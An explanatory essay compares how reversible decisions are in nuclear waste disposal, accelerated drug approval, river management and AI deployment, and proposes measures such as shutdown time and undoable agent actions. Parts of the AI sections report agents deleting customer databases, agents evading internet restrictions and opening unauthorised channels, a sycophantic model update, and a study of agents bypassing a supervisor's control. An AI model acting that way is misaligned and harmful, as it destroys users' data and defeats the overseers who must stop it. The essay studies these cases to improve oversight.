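The most radioactive waste from nuclear power stations stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Most countries with a lot of it plan to bury it hundreds of metres down, in rock that should isolate it without maintenance. In 2007 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency began a four-year project on whether later generations should be able to reverse that decision.

The agency defines reversibility as the ability, in principle, to undo decisions made while planning, building and filling a repository, and retrievability as the ability, in principle, to recover the waste once it is in place. A government can cancel a planned tunnel without moving any waste, but it can undo the decision to fill one only if the waste is retrievable. Because the definitions require these abilities only in principle, with no limit on time or cost, a repository could meet both and still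 take decades to empty.

A diagram in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012) shows four options at each decision point: follow the planned path, continue on a modified one, go back, or re-evaluate. The agency also drew up a scale showing how retrieval gets harder as a repository fills and closes. It intended the scale as an aid to public discussion and tested it with interested groups in several countries.

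| Stage | Where the waste package is | What retrieval would involve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store | Picking it up |
| 2 | In its disposal tunnel, still open | Running the placement machinery backwards |
| 3 | In a sealed tunnel | Removing the seal first |
| 4 | In a sealed zone of the repository | Digging out the access galleries as well |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Reopening or replacing the shafts |
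| 6 | In the repository in the distant future | Mining for waste whose containers may have failed |

Retrieval gets slower and more expensive at each stage, but the waste becomes safer without human care because each seal adds a barrier. An open tunnel needs ventilation, maintenance, guards and a government that still pays for them. Keeping waste easy to retrieve for centuries therefore relies on institutions lasting that long, which is why few experts want a repository to stay at stage 2 forever.

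### Cigéo: reversible by law

France plans to bury its most dangerous nuclear waste at Cigéo, a repository about 500 metres down in clay in the east of the country. Parliament made deep burial the reference solution in 2006 and required it to be reversible. According to *Un projet de stockage profond flexible et réversible*, a leaflet from the French waste agency Andra, burial must stay reversible for at least 100 years from the arrival of the first package. Andra would then close the site in steps, starting with the disposal tunnels and ending with the shafts.

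In July 2016 a second law defined the requirement. Landais (2017), in *ANDRA update*, translates the definition as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in phases, or to re-evaluate earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. The law sets four requirements. Andra must build gradually, so that later sections can use newer knowledge. The design must be adaptable, for instance to different kinds of waste if France changes its energy policy. The operator must be able to vary the schedule, and must be able to take waste packages out again.

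Andra designed the tunnels with retrieval in mind. For high-level waste it plans narrow horizontal tunnels with a steel lining, which keeps the clay from closing around the packages. Ceramic pads help each thick steel container slide, so a robot can push it in and pull it out. Intermediate-level waste goes into larger tunnels, where remote-controlled machines stack concrete containers and could unstack them. *Retrieval of High Level Waste for the Cigéo Project* (Bosgiraud, Dumont and colleagues, 2016) describes a practical retrieval test. A test is much better evidence than a drawing, but it can't reproduce the effects of a century of corrosion and rock pressure on the lining.

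The repository is to open with a pilot phase, after which Parliament votes again on whether to continue. Andra has already had to write down objectives and success criteria for the technical side of the pilot, and the French nuclear safety authority (ASNR) lists these among the documents behind its opinion on the licence application, *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025). Most of the developers who staged the AI releases of 2026 published nothing similar. Regular reviews are meant to check that the repository stays reversible. In *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025), a working group of Anccli, the national association of local committees that monitor nuclear sites, proposes that these reviews keep the same format for decades and that each one compare forecasts with results for all four parts of the law. Otherwise, a slow loss of reversibility could pass unnoticed.

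Some people doubt that Cigéo will stay reversible for the hundred years the law requires. A French parliamentary commission's report on nuclear safety, in an extract reposted by Bure en Retz, found that reversibility seemed possible only in the first few decades of operation. The environmental federation France Nature Environnement told the commission that nobody would ever be able to recover the packages. A report annexed to a Sénat document argues that Andra should isolate each filled tunnel behind a watertight structure instead of leaving it open. It expects packages to be retrieved only if Cigéo malfunctions. Cigéo does not hold any waste yet, so these forecasts are untested.

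### Asse II: retrieval that nobody planned

Germany is now trying to recover radioactive waste that the operator of Asse II, a disused salt mine in Lower Saxony, stored without planning for its retrieval. Between 1967 and 1978, the operator put 125,787 drums and packages of low- and intermediate-level waste into 13 old mining chambers, according to *What is Asse?*, published by BGE, the federal company that now runs the mine.

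At first workers stacked the drums, but from 1971 they mostly tipped them in with a wheel loader, which was cheaper and exposed staff to less radiation. BGE's *Radioactive waste in the Asse II mine* reports that the operator had no plans for retrieval, disregarded damage to the containers, and relied on the salt to hold the waste. This was legal at the time. Given the lower exposure, tipping the drums would look sensible today if the salt had stayed dry and stable.

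Salt water is flowing into the mine, and the rock is weakening. Since 2013 the law has required BGE to recover the waste before closing the mine, because nobody can show that leaving it there would be safe. The recovery has no precedent anywhere in the world. According to BGE's *Projektleistungsbericht 2017* (2026), the galleries beside the chambers are too damaged to use, so the company must sink a new shaft and dig a second mine next to the old one. The old records are incomplete and partly wrong, and BGE assumes that some drums are mislabelled.

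In 2020 BGE planned to start retrieval in 2033, but it gave up that date in April 2026, as BGE's *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (2026) explains. It now expects to start clearing the site for the shaft in 2031 and to have the hoist ready in 2039. It can't begin digging the retrieval mine until then, and it has not set a new date for bringing up the first drum. It must also control the water flowing into the mine. The main collection point dried up in 2024, and miners have been searching for the water elsewhere in the mine since.

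Germany spent about €2.0 billion on Asse II from 2009 to the end of 2024, according to the environment ministry's *Bericht über Kosten und Finanzierung der Entsorgung bestrahlter Brennelemente und radioaktiver Abfälle* (2025). It spent another €191 million in 2025. The two sums come to about €17,000 for each drum or package, and none has been recovered yet. In the Bundestag's *Fortgang, Kostenentwicklung und Verwaltungssteuerung bei der Rückholung der radioaktiven Abfälle* (2026), the government told opposition MPs that it still could not estimate the total cost. The MPs had cited a BGE figure of about €4.7 billion, give or take 30%, for the preparations alone.

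Taxpayers are paying for Asse II, although about two thirds of the waste by volume came from power companies' facilities. In 2017, the companies running Germany's nuclear power stations paid €24.1 billion into a public fund that covers storage and disposal of most of their other waste. Much of the money for Asse II goes on keeping the mine usable while planning continues. When the mine came under nuclear law in 2009, its previous operator had been preparing to close it and had hardly invested in it for years. BGE now has to maintain more than 12 kilometres of tunnels to keep retrieval possible.

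Andra's extra engineering will also cost a lot, and France may never use it. Asse II gives an idea of what retrieval costs when nobody has prepared for it, but it doesn't prove that every repository should be designed for retrieval, since most well-chosen sites may never need it.

### Drugs that regulators approve early

Drug developers normally test a medicine in phases before they can sell it. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take it so that researchers can check its safety and find a suitable dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of randomly assigned patients. Testing often stops partway. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that only about a third of the drugs that enter phase 2 go on to phase 3, and about 25–30% of those go further.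 After approval, companies and regulators keep watching for harms too rare to appear in the trials.

Patients with serious conditions that lack a good treatment can die while waiting for phase 3 results. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval. A company may sell a drug based on an early measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, if it then runs a trial to confirm that benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Unlike a staged release, accelerated approval gives every eligible patient access at once and relies on withdrawal to correct a mistake.

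### Makena

In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. It became the only drug approved in the United States to prevent a further premature birth. The approval relied on one trial of 463 women, in which 37% of those who got the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. Fewer early births should mean healthier babies, but the trial was too small to show that directly, so the FDA required a larger one.

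The confirming trial, PROLONG, had 1,708 participants. In the results, which came out in 2019, 11.0% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo. The babies in the Makena group were no healthier either. The FDA later concluded that, since nobody had shown that the drug worked, "no level of risk is justified".

PROLONG began in 2009, before the approval, and still took about nine years. Many American doctors were already using the hormone when it began, so pregnant women had little reason to accept up to a 50% chance of not receiving it. Only about a quarter of the participants were in the United States, and most of the rest were in Russia and Ukraine. Belief that something works makes it harder to test, as METR also found when programmers refused to do half of their work without AI.

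The recruitment problem allowed Covis Pharma, which owned Makena by the end, to argue that PROLONG's participants were at lower risk than the American women in the first trial, and that the drug might still help those at high risk. This was a reasonable hypothesis, but the first trial's result might also have been partly luck, because its placebo group had an unusually high rate of early births. Reuters' *US FDA withdraws approval for Covis Pharma's preterm birth prevention drug* (2023) reported that Covis asked the FDA to narrow the drug's use and wait for another study.

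| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
| 2019 | PROLONG finds no benefit; an advisory panel votes 9–7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal; Covis asks for a hearing |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place, and a panel votes 14–1 for withdrawal |
| March 2023 | Covis offers to withdraw the drug over several months |
| April 6, 2023 | The FDA rejects that plan and ends the approval at once |

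Makena stayed on sale for about four years after its confirming trial had failed. The FDA had to offer Covis a formal hearing, which took two years to arrange, and Covis could keep selling the drug in the meantime, so the delay earned it money. The FDA also had little practice in forcing a withdrawal. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, confirming trials often run late, and when they failed the agency had mostly relied on companies to withdraw drugs voluntarily. Some of the delay was due to honest doubt, since the first panel was almost evenly split and women at risk had no approved alternative.

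The final order stopped further distribution of Makena and its generic copies, but according to Managed Healthcare Executive, the FDA recognised that pharmacies and clinics already had some stock. The order also came too late for women who had already completed a course of weekly injections that probably did not help them.

### What Congress changed

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirming trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The FDA must set conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date, and companies must report their progress every six months. A company that does not pursue its trial diligently breaks the law. The Act also replaced the formal hearing with a shorter process that gives the company an explanation, a chance to meet the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal.

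Requiring the trial to start early would not have helped much with Makena, since PROLONG was already running when the FDA approved the drug. The enrolment targets might have helped more, and the shorter process almost certainly would have. The FDA first used that process on Pepaxto, a cancer drug whose confirming trial had suggested that patients taking it might die sooner. The withdrawal took about seven months, from the proposal in July 2023 to the final decision in February 2024, compared with two and a half years for Makena. But the manufacturer had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States, so few patients depended on it, and the FDA has yet to show that it can move as fast against a popular drug.

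### Learning from a river

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues advised managers to treat each policy as an experiment in their 1978 book *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*. Like Collingridge two years later, they thought that experts could not predict the effects of a large project well enough in advance. In their method, scientists and managers first build a simple model of the river or fishery together, which brings out their disagreements. They then choose an action whose results would help settle them, write down what they expect, measure what happens, and change the policy accordingly.

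This is more demanding than trying something and adjusting it when it goes wrong. Suppose managers of a fishery halve the catch and the number of fish rises. The cause may be the smaller catch or a warm year. If the managers halve the catch in only some bays, they can tell which it was, though fishers in those bays will reasonably ask why they have to catch less for the sake of an experiment.

Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona became the best-known test of the idea in a river. Since engineers closed it in 1963, it has held back most of the sand that once flowed into the Grand Canyon. It also ended the spring floods that had lifted sand from the riverbed onto the banks, and the sandbars that campers and wildlife used began to wash away. Nobody was going to remove the dam, which stores water and supplies electricity to millions of people, but its operators could change how much water they released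 and when.

In March 1996 they released about 1,270 cubic metres a second for a week, far more than usual. Many scientists had thought that sand from tributaries built up on the riverbed for years, and that a flood would move it onto the banks. The sandbars grew, but much of the new sand came from the underwater parts of existing bars, and the river carried a good deal of it away within months. Sand turned out not to stay on the riverbed for long, so a flood would have to follow soon after a tributary had delivered more.

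The operators tested this with shorter floods in 2004 and 2008. In 2012 the government adopted a protocol that allows a flood when monitoring shows that enough new sand has arrived. AI developers rarely announce triggers like this, which link a specific measurement to a specific action in advance. The operators released floods in five of the next seven autumns. Sandbars generally grew after each flood and then shrank again, so the floods offset part of the dam's effect but must be repeated indefinitely.

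Other results were harder to interpret. The spring 2008 flood led to a surge in rainbow trout, an introduced species that eats and competes with the humpback chub, a threatened native fish. Between 2003 and 2006, crews had removed trout from one stretch of the river, and the chub increased. But drought had warmed the river during the same years, and chub like warmer water, so nobody could say how much the removal had helped. The Zuni people objected to the killing of so many fish in a place they hold sacred.

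Officials have also put other needs ahead of the protocol. In 2021 they decided against a flood because the reservoir was very low, although enough sand had arrived for one. After a flood in April 2023, engineers found damage in the pipes that carry water around the turbines. These pipes are the only practical way to make a large flood, and the operators had to limit their use. Even with a clear trigger and good monitoring, the equipment needed to act on them can fail.

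### Why most programmes never start

Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist at the University of British Columbia who had worked with Holling on the method, became one of its sternest critics. In 1997 he reviewed 25 attempts to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large experiments, and he thought only two of those were well designed. Ten years later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, he reviewed more than 100 cases. Most had failed because nobody ever carried out an experiment. Among the few experiments that went ahead, monitoring was often poor.

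Walters blamed institutions more than science. Agencies lacked the money for the extra monitoring. Decision-makers did not want to admit publicly, by running an experiment, that they were unsure. Most programmes also lacked anyone willing to do years of hard organising work. In 1997 he had described another obstacle, which was that researchers kept improving their computer models in the hope of avoiding a risky experiment.

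Glen Canyon had a legal mandate, funding and a clear decision-maker, which most of the others lacked. A 1992 law required the government to protect the Grand Canyon when it operated the dam, and sales of the dam's electricity paid for most of the monitoring. The Secretary of the Interior made the decisions, with advice from a standing group that included states, tribes, power customers and environmentalists. Critics complained that the group spent years arguing over what the programme was for, but it did get the floods released.

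### What reversal needs

Money for reversal has to be available before anyone knows whether they will need it. The 1996 flood cost about $2.5 million in lost electricity, a small sum for a dam of that size, whereas Germany is paying for Asse II out of each year's federal budget. Who pays also matters. Makena's manufacturer had to fund the trial that could end its sales, so it had little reason to hurry. An AI company that funds its own post-release monitoring is in a similar position.

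One body also needs the authority to act and a rule that makes it act in time. The FDA had authority over Makena from the beginning, and had settled in 2011 what the confirming trial would measure. But no rule required anyone to withdraw the drug by a certain date if the trial failed, so it stayed on sale by default. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause a job unless they can clear an alert within 30 minutes is better in this respect, because the default is to pause.

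People also have to keep showing that the reversal works. Andra has tested its machinery without real waste, and the Colorado River's operators learned of the damaged pipes only after using them. OpenAI's staff expected an automatic stop in September that did not happen. A successful drill becomes weaker evidence each year, as equipment ages and the people who ran it leave.

A decision becomes harder to reverse as more people rely on it, and evidence for reversing it can become harder to gather. A fair trial of Makena was harder to run because doctors were already prescribing it. Cities and farms need the water behind Glen Canyon Dam, so the government never seriously considered removing the dam and experimented only with its water releases. At Cigéo, engineers will deliberately make the waste harder to retrieve with each seal, because they think the added safety is worth more than the option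 of retrieving it. AI developers can rarely justify making reversal harder on those grounds, since a model doesn't become safer because more people depend on it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Withdrawing an open-weight model differs from both recovering nuclear waste and withdrawing a drug, because model weights can be copied easily and do not expire. BGE's task is enormous, but the company knows which 13 chambers hold the waste, and the drums will not spread to others. Doses of Makena are gone once patients have taken them, and leftover stock in clinics would have expired. A closer comparison for open weights might be an invasive species, such as the trout in the Colorado, which keep breeding after people stop introducing them.

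A hosted model is much easier to reverse than any of these cases. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 less than five hours after a government order, while withdrawing Makena took four years after its trial failed, and retrieving the waste from Asse II will take decades. AI developers who copied the pace of the older fields would give up speed, their main advantage.

Slow evidence is also less useful for AI because the technology changes quickly. PROLONG took nine years, and Cigéo's pilot phase may last longer. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview within about five months. Developers would replace a model several times during a trial as long as PROLONG, and the result might not apply to its successors.

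A popular model does reach enough people to reveal some harms quickly. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial of PROLONG's size would have only about a 16% chance of including a single case, but a million users would produce about 100 in a week if the fault acted that fast. To tell these cases apart from harm that would have happened anyway, the developer needs a comparison group, which it can easily create by giving some users the new model later than others. PROLONG's recruiters could no longer form such a group in the United States because too many doctors had already made up their minds about the drug.

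To detect harms that build up slowly, a developer or hospital would have to follow the same people for as long as the harm takes to appear, as drug trials do. A million people using a model for a week can't show how a year of use affects a doctor's ability to spot adenomas.

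## Measuring reversibility before release: the cases compared

Andra tested how to pull waste packages out of Cigéo's tunnels before France had buried any there. AI developers and their customers could also rehearse a withdrawal before release. They could take one measurement for each of the four layers, recording how long it takes to stop the model, what share of its copies somebody controls, what share of an agent's actions people can undo, and how long users need to get back to work without it.

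### Four measures and how to take them

For access, the measure is the time between a decision to stop a model and the moment it stops. A developer can find this with a drill in which someone raises a test alert without warning the staff on duty, the team stops a real but unimportant job, and an observer times them. The result is misleading if timing starts too late. The 35 seconds in OpenAI's *Control Room* are counted from "a decision to intervene", so they leave out any earlier confusion, like that NDTV reported in the September run. The observer should therefore time two stages, from alert to decision and from decision to stop. Users lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the government's order, but about nine hours after officials had given Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. A drill can't easily reproduce the delay before the order, because everyone in a drill agrees that the model has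 to stop.

For copies, the measure is the share of copies of the weights that the developer could delete or disable, though the number outside its control, and who has them, is more informative. The test is an inventory of every place that stores the weights, including backups, cloud partners and customers' own machines, with the name of a person who can act at each one. Suppose a developer holds 50 copies, its cloud partners hold 10, and a customer holds one that it won't return. The developer controls 60 of 61 copies, or 98%, but that figure is meaningless if the customer publishes its copy. An inventory misses stolen copies and models that others have trained on the model's answers.

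For effects, the measure is the share of an agent's permitted actions that somebody can undo. In a restore test, staff let the agent take each kind of action on a duplicate of the real system, then try to restore the earlier state without the agent's help. The share should leave out actions that change nothing. Waghmare and Sufi put 62.1% of the tools they rated in that class, so if such actions counted, an agent with the same mix of tools would score at least 62% even if nobody could undo anything it changed. A high share can also hide one disastrous action. An agent with 20 kinds of action scores 95% if staff can reverse all of them except deleting the customer database.

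Reliance can be measured by the time and cost for users to resume their work without the model. A company can rehearse its exit by moving some real work to the fallback and recording output until it recovers. Suppose a team that normally closes 400 cases a week closes 240 in the first week of a rehearsal, 320 in the second and 400 in the third. It needed two weeks to recover and lost 240 cases, or three fifths of a normal week's work. To test what happens if every model disappears at once, the company has to schedule days without any AI. Both tests can make withdrawal look too easy if staff postpone difficult tasks or the most dependent people don't take part.

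Reliance is also hard to measure before release because nobody relies on the model yet. A developer can ask its pilot customers to rehearse an exit, but they will have used the model for only a few weeks. At that point, a buyer can usefully record how its staff perform without the model, as the Polish colonoscopy centres did.

Averaging the four results would be a mistake, because a model with perfect scores on three measures and zero on the fourth would average 75%. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for a different set of scores, under which a regulator approves a deployment only if each of five dimensions reaches its threshold. One of them, Control, covers shutdown and human override, but none covers copies or reliance. The rule also needs a correction, because Saparning defines Risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires it to be above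 the threshold. Saparning presumably means a high score to indicate low risk.

### The cases side by side

Most of these values are unknown for the cases where someone had to withdraw a model, stop an agent or repair what it did.

| Case | Time from decision to stop | Copies under control of those withdrawing it | Effects restored | Users back at work | First layer to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
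| GPT-4o's flattering update, 2025 | About 24 hours | All | Unknown | At once, on the previous version | Effects |
| GPT-4o's first removal, 2025 | Unknown | All | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI restored it within a week | Reliance |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Under 5 hours from the order | All | Unknown | At once for programmers using Opus 4.8; others unknown | None known |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Unknown | All | Unknown | More than seven months | Reliance |
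| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Unknown | None of the downloads | Unknown | Unknown; copies stayed available | Copies |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Unknown | None of the downloads | Unknown | Unknown; copies stayed available | Copies |
| VibeVoice, 2025 | Unknown | None of the downloads | Unknown | Unknown; copies stayed available | Copies |
| SaaStr's database, 2025 | Unknown | All | All records, by the customer | Unknown | Effects |
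| PocketOS's database, 2026 | Unknown | All | All data, by the hosting company | About 30 hours | Effects |
| OpenAI's research run, September 2026 | About 2.5 hours from the alert | All | Unknown | Unknown | Access |

No case has a known value for every measure. Only in the two cases of deleted databases, where the loss was easy to see, do outsiders know what people managed to restore. No public account covers what people did on the advice of the flattering version of GPT-4o, or with Fable 5 in its first three days.

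The cases are most alike on access. In every case where the time is known, the people in charge stopped the hosted model within about a day. The one failure of access, OpenAI's September run, lasted only hours.

Someone could usually have predicted which layer would fail first by checking a few facts beforehand. In all three cases where copies were the first layer to fail, the publisher had released the weights. The two agents that destroyed databases had access to live data. The Pentagon and ChatGPT's subscribers had both built their work or habits around a model for about a year or longer. An inventory of copies, a list of permissions and a rehearsed exit would have shown most of this without anyone having to predict what would go wrong.

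Effects, copies and reliance become hard to reverse at very different speeds. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and people had copied WizardLM-2 within hours, but reliance took months to build. An organisation that measures reliance only after release can still act on the result, but it has to measure before release whether effects and copies can be reversed.

Similar failures cause very different amounts of disruption depending on whether a replacement is ready. US government orders forced both programmers using Fable 5 and the Pentagon to give up a model. The programmers could switch to Opus 4.8 the same day, but the Pentagon first had to approve a replacement.

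These ten cases are a biased sample of withdrawals, because journalists write about the ones that go wrong and developers often retire hosted models without much public notice. The table can show how each layer fails, but not how often.

### When a restriction stops working

A shutdown drill ends when the model stops, but some agents can find another way to do what someone has forbidden. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) ask whether people can withdraw an ability from a group of agents and prevent them from regaining it as they adapt.

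Their example is a delivery company run by four kinds of agent. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out the vehicles, and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes while deliveries continue elsewhere. As the agents improve, checkers save verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken links. The supervisor can still withhold routes as before, but this no longer closes the region, because a checker can pass a saved route through a repaired link to a dispatcher, which sends the vehicles in.

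Only an attempt to close the region could have exposed the problem. The company's ordinary figures would not have revealed it, since deliveries had become faster and every agent had acted within its role.

Han and Boyle count a restriction as workable only if it keeps the risk of the forbidden effect below a set limit and useful service above a set minimum. Suppose the supervisor accepts at most a 1% chance that a vehicle enters the closed region and wants at least 80% of other deliveries to continue. Before the agents improve, withholding routes might leave a 0.5% risk and let 95% of other deliveries continue, which passes. After they improve, the same restriction might leave a 40% risk, which fails. Shutting the company down removes the risk but stops every delivery, so it fails too. The system is reversible as long as at least one restriction passes.

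They propose adding a second control before the first one fails. In the example, a gate lets a vehicle leave only if it has current permission for its region, so an old route alone is not enough. They concede that such a gate is easy to add once somebody knows about the bypass, and that the hard part is knowing about it in advance.

The supervisor also needs evidence that a control works. If one agent hands its dispatch authority to another and nobody records it, the gate may still hold, but the supervisor can't confirm this from the records. Han and Boyle therefore propose a "revocability record" for each control, which states what it blocks, what it assumes, what evidence supports it, and which changes should trigger a new check. A new communication link would be such a change for the gate.

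Something similar has happened in practice. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had first got around restrictions on internet access and set up unauthorised communication channels. But *From Emergence to Reversibility* is a research agenda with no experiments, and its central quantity will be hard to estimate. The risk figure is the worst case across the adaptations the supervisor has thought to include, so it leaves out any bypass the supervisor did not foresee.

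Han and Boyle suggest a small study that could test part of the idea. Researchers would start several groups of agents from the same history, let each group save and delegate different things, and then give them all the same restriction. They would define the forbidden effect beforehand so that nobody could make a design look safe by narrowing the definition later. A developer could use this method in its drills by leaving a restriction in place for several days while the agents keep working, then checking whether it still holds.

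They also think that stopping a system should require less evidence than restarting it, and that different people should hold the two powers. The Commerce Department held both in the Fable 5 case.

### Can anyone measure the cost ratio?

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, start from a different worry, which is that AI makes it cheap to act on decisions at scale. They argue that people don't have to prove an AI system always right if they keep it from making irreversible decisions, controlling critical resources or expanding its own powers. To describe how easily decisions turn into action, they define "deployment friction" as

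friction = cost of carrying out a decision reliably ÷ cost of making the decision.

Shu and Wei expect friction to fall as AI connects directly to other software, leading organisations to hand over more decisions. A company could measure both costs for a narrow task, although the cost of reliable execution includes checks and corrections that are hard to price. But they give no estimates, and they name the lack of calibration as their main limitation.

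A more serious problem is that the ratio can move the wrong way. Suppose a clerk spends $20 of time deciding whether to grant a refund, and issuing it costs $2, so friction is 0.1. An AI system then decides for $0.02 and issues the refund for $0.20. The process is now 100 times cheaper, but friction has risen to 10 because the cost of deciding fell by a larger factor than the cost of acting. The total cost per decision would describe the change better. The ratio also leaves out the cost of undoing an action, so it can't measure reversibility even when calculated correctly.

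A more useful quantity in the same framework is φ, which Shu and Wei define as the fraction of a system's decisions that it may put into effect without any real possibility of outside reversal. They want φ to be zero for AI wherever reversal would be very costly. A company could estimate it from an agent's permissions and logs. φ is close to the complement of the effects measure, but has the advantage of counting decisions actually made. However, an agent that can delete a database but does so once in a million actions would have a low φ, so the company still needs the list of possible actions.

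### What frameworks and standards ask for

Few existing rules require any of these tests. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The code commits developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks become unacceptable. It lists staged access as one possible safeguard. Developers should also protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, unless the model is weaker than one already open to download. None of these commitments requires developers to report how long a recall would take or whether they have rehearsed one.

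Developers who sign the code must also send the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. The report has to justify accepting the risks and name foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. A failed shutdown drill would be sensible to include, but a developer that never held a drill would have no drill results to report.

After an accident, officials may learn how long it actually took to stop the system. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that developers must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include a timeline and the corrective actions they took. Such reports would be better evidence than a drill, but they are available only after a serious incident has happened.

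METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) comes closer to requiring the four measures. METR wrote it as a hypothetical developer's policy, drawing on the EU code and a California law, and does not present it as its own recommendation. The developer would tell governments every three months how many staff can reach the servers that store the weights, which sensitive permissions its models have, and how much it relies on them in critical areas such as training other models. These items relate to copies, effects and reliance, but they describe the developer's current position without testing whether the developer could change it.

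The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary risk management framework. Saparning points out that it sets no thresholds or decision rules, so a company can follow it and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital. The EU's exit-plan rules for financial firms go further than any of these, but they bind the buyers of technology services, not the developers.

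Developers' policies are changing too quickly to be a stable standard. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, which it called outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI has published Control Room's 35-second limit, but CIOL notes that it has released no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. Anthropic's published tests mainly covered detection, Axios reported.

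### Why a score falls after release

A reversibility score describes a deployment on the day of the test, and later decisions can lower it even if the model stays the same. The dental practice's score for reliance, for example, would have dropped when its receptionist left. Shu and Wei describe the same process in larger organisations, where staff redesign their tools around the model's output, managers cut jobs, and procedures for unusual cases fall out of use. Each change makes sense by itself but makes the deployment harder to reverse.

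Heavier use raises the risk of irreversible loss even when the share of reversible actions stays constant. If each action has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss in *N* independent actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in 100,000, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day has about a 26% chance of causing at least one loss in a month, and at 10,000 actions a day the chance is about 95%. Mistakes by copies of the same model are probably not independent, so losses may come in clusters.

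The other layers can change faster. An employee can give an agent a new account in a minute, which makes last month's restore test out of date. If a developer lets one large customer run the model on the customer's own servers, the developer can no longer delete that copy by itself. Shutdown procedures become less reliable as engineers change the systems around them.

A sensible schedule would therefore differ by layer. Companies should repeat the restore test whenever an agent gets a new permission, the inventory whenever an outsider receives the weights, and the shutdown drill after any major change to the systems that run the model. Reliance grows slowly enough to test on fixed dates. In its code, the European Commission already asks developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if the way people use a model changes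 materially. Testing reliance every six months would have warned OpenAI twice about reliance on GPT-4o before it removed the model in August 2025.
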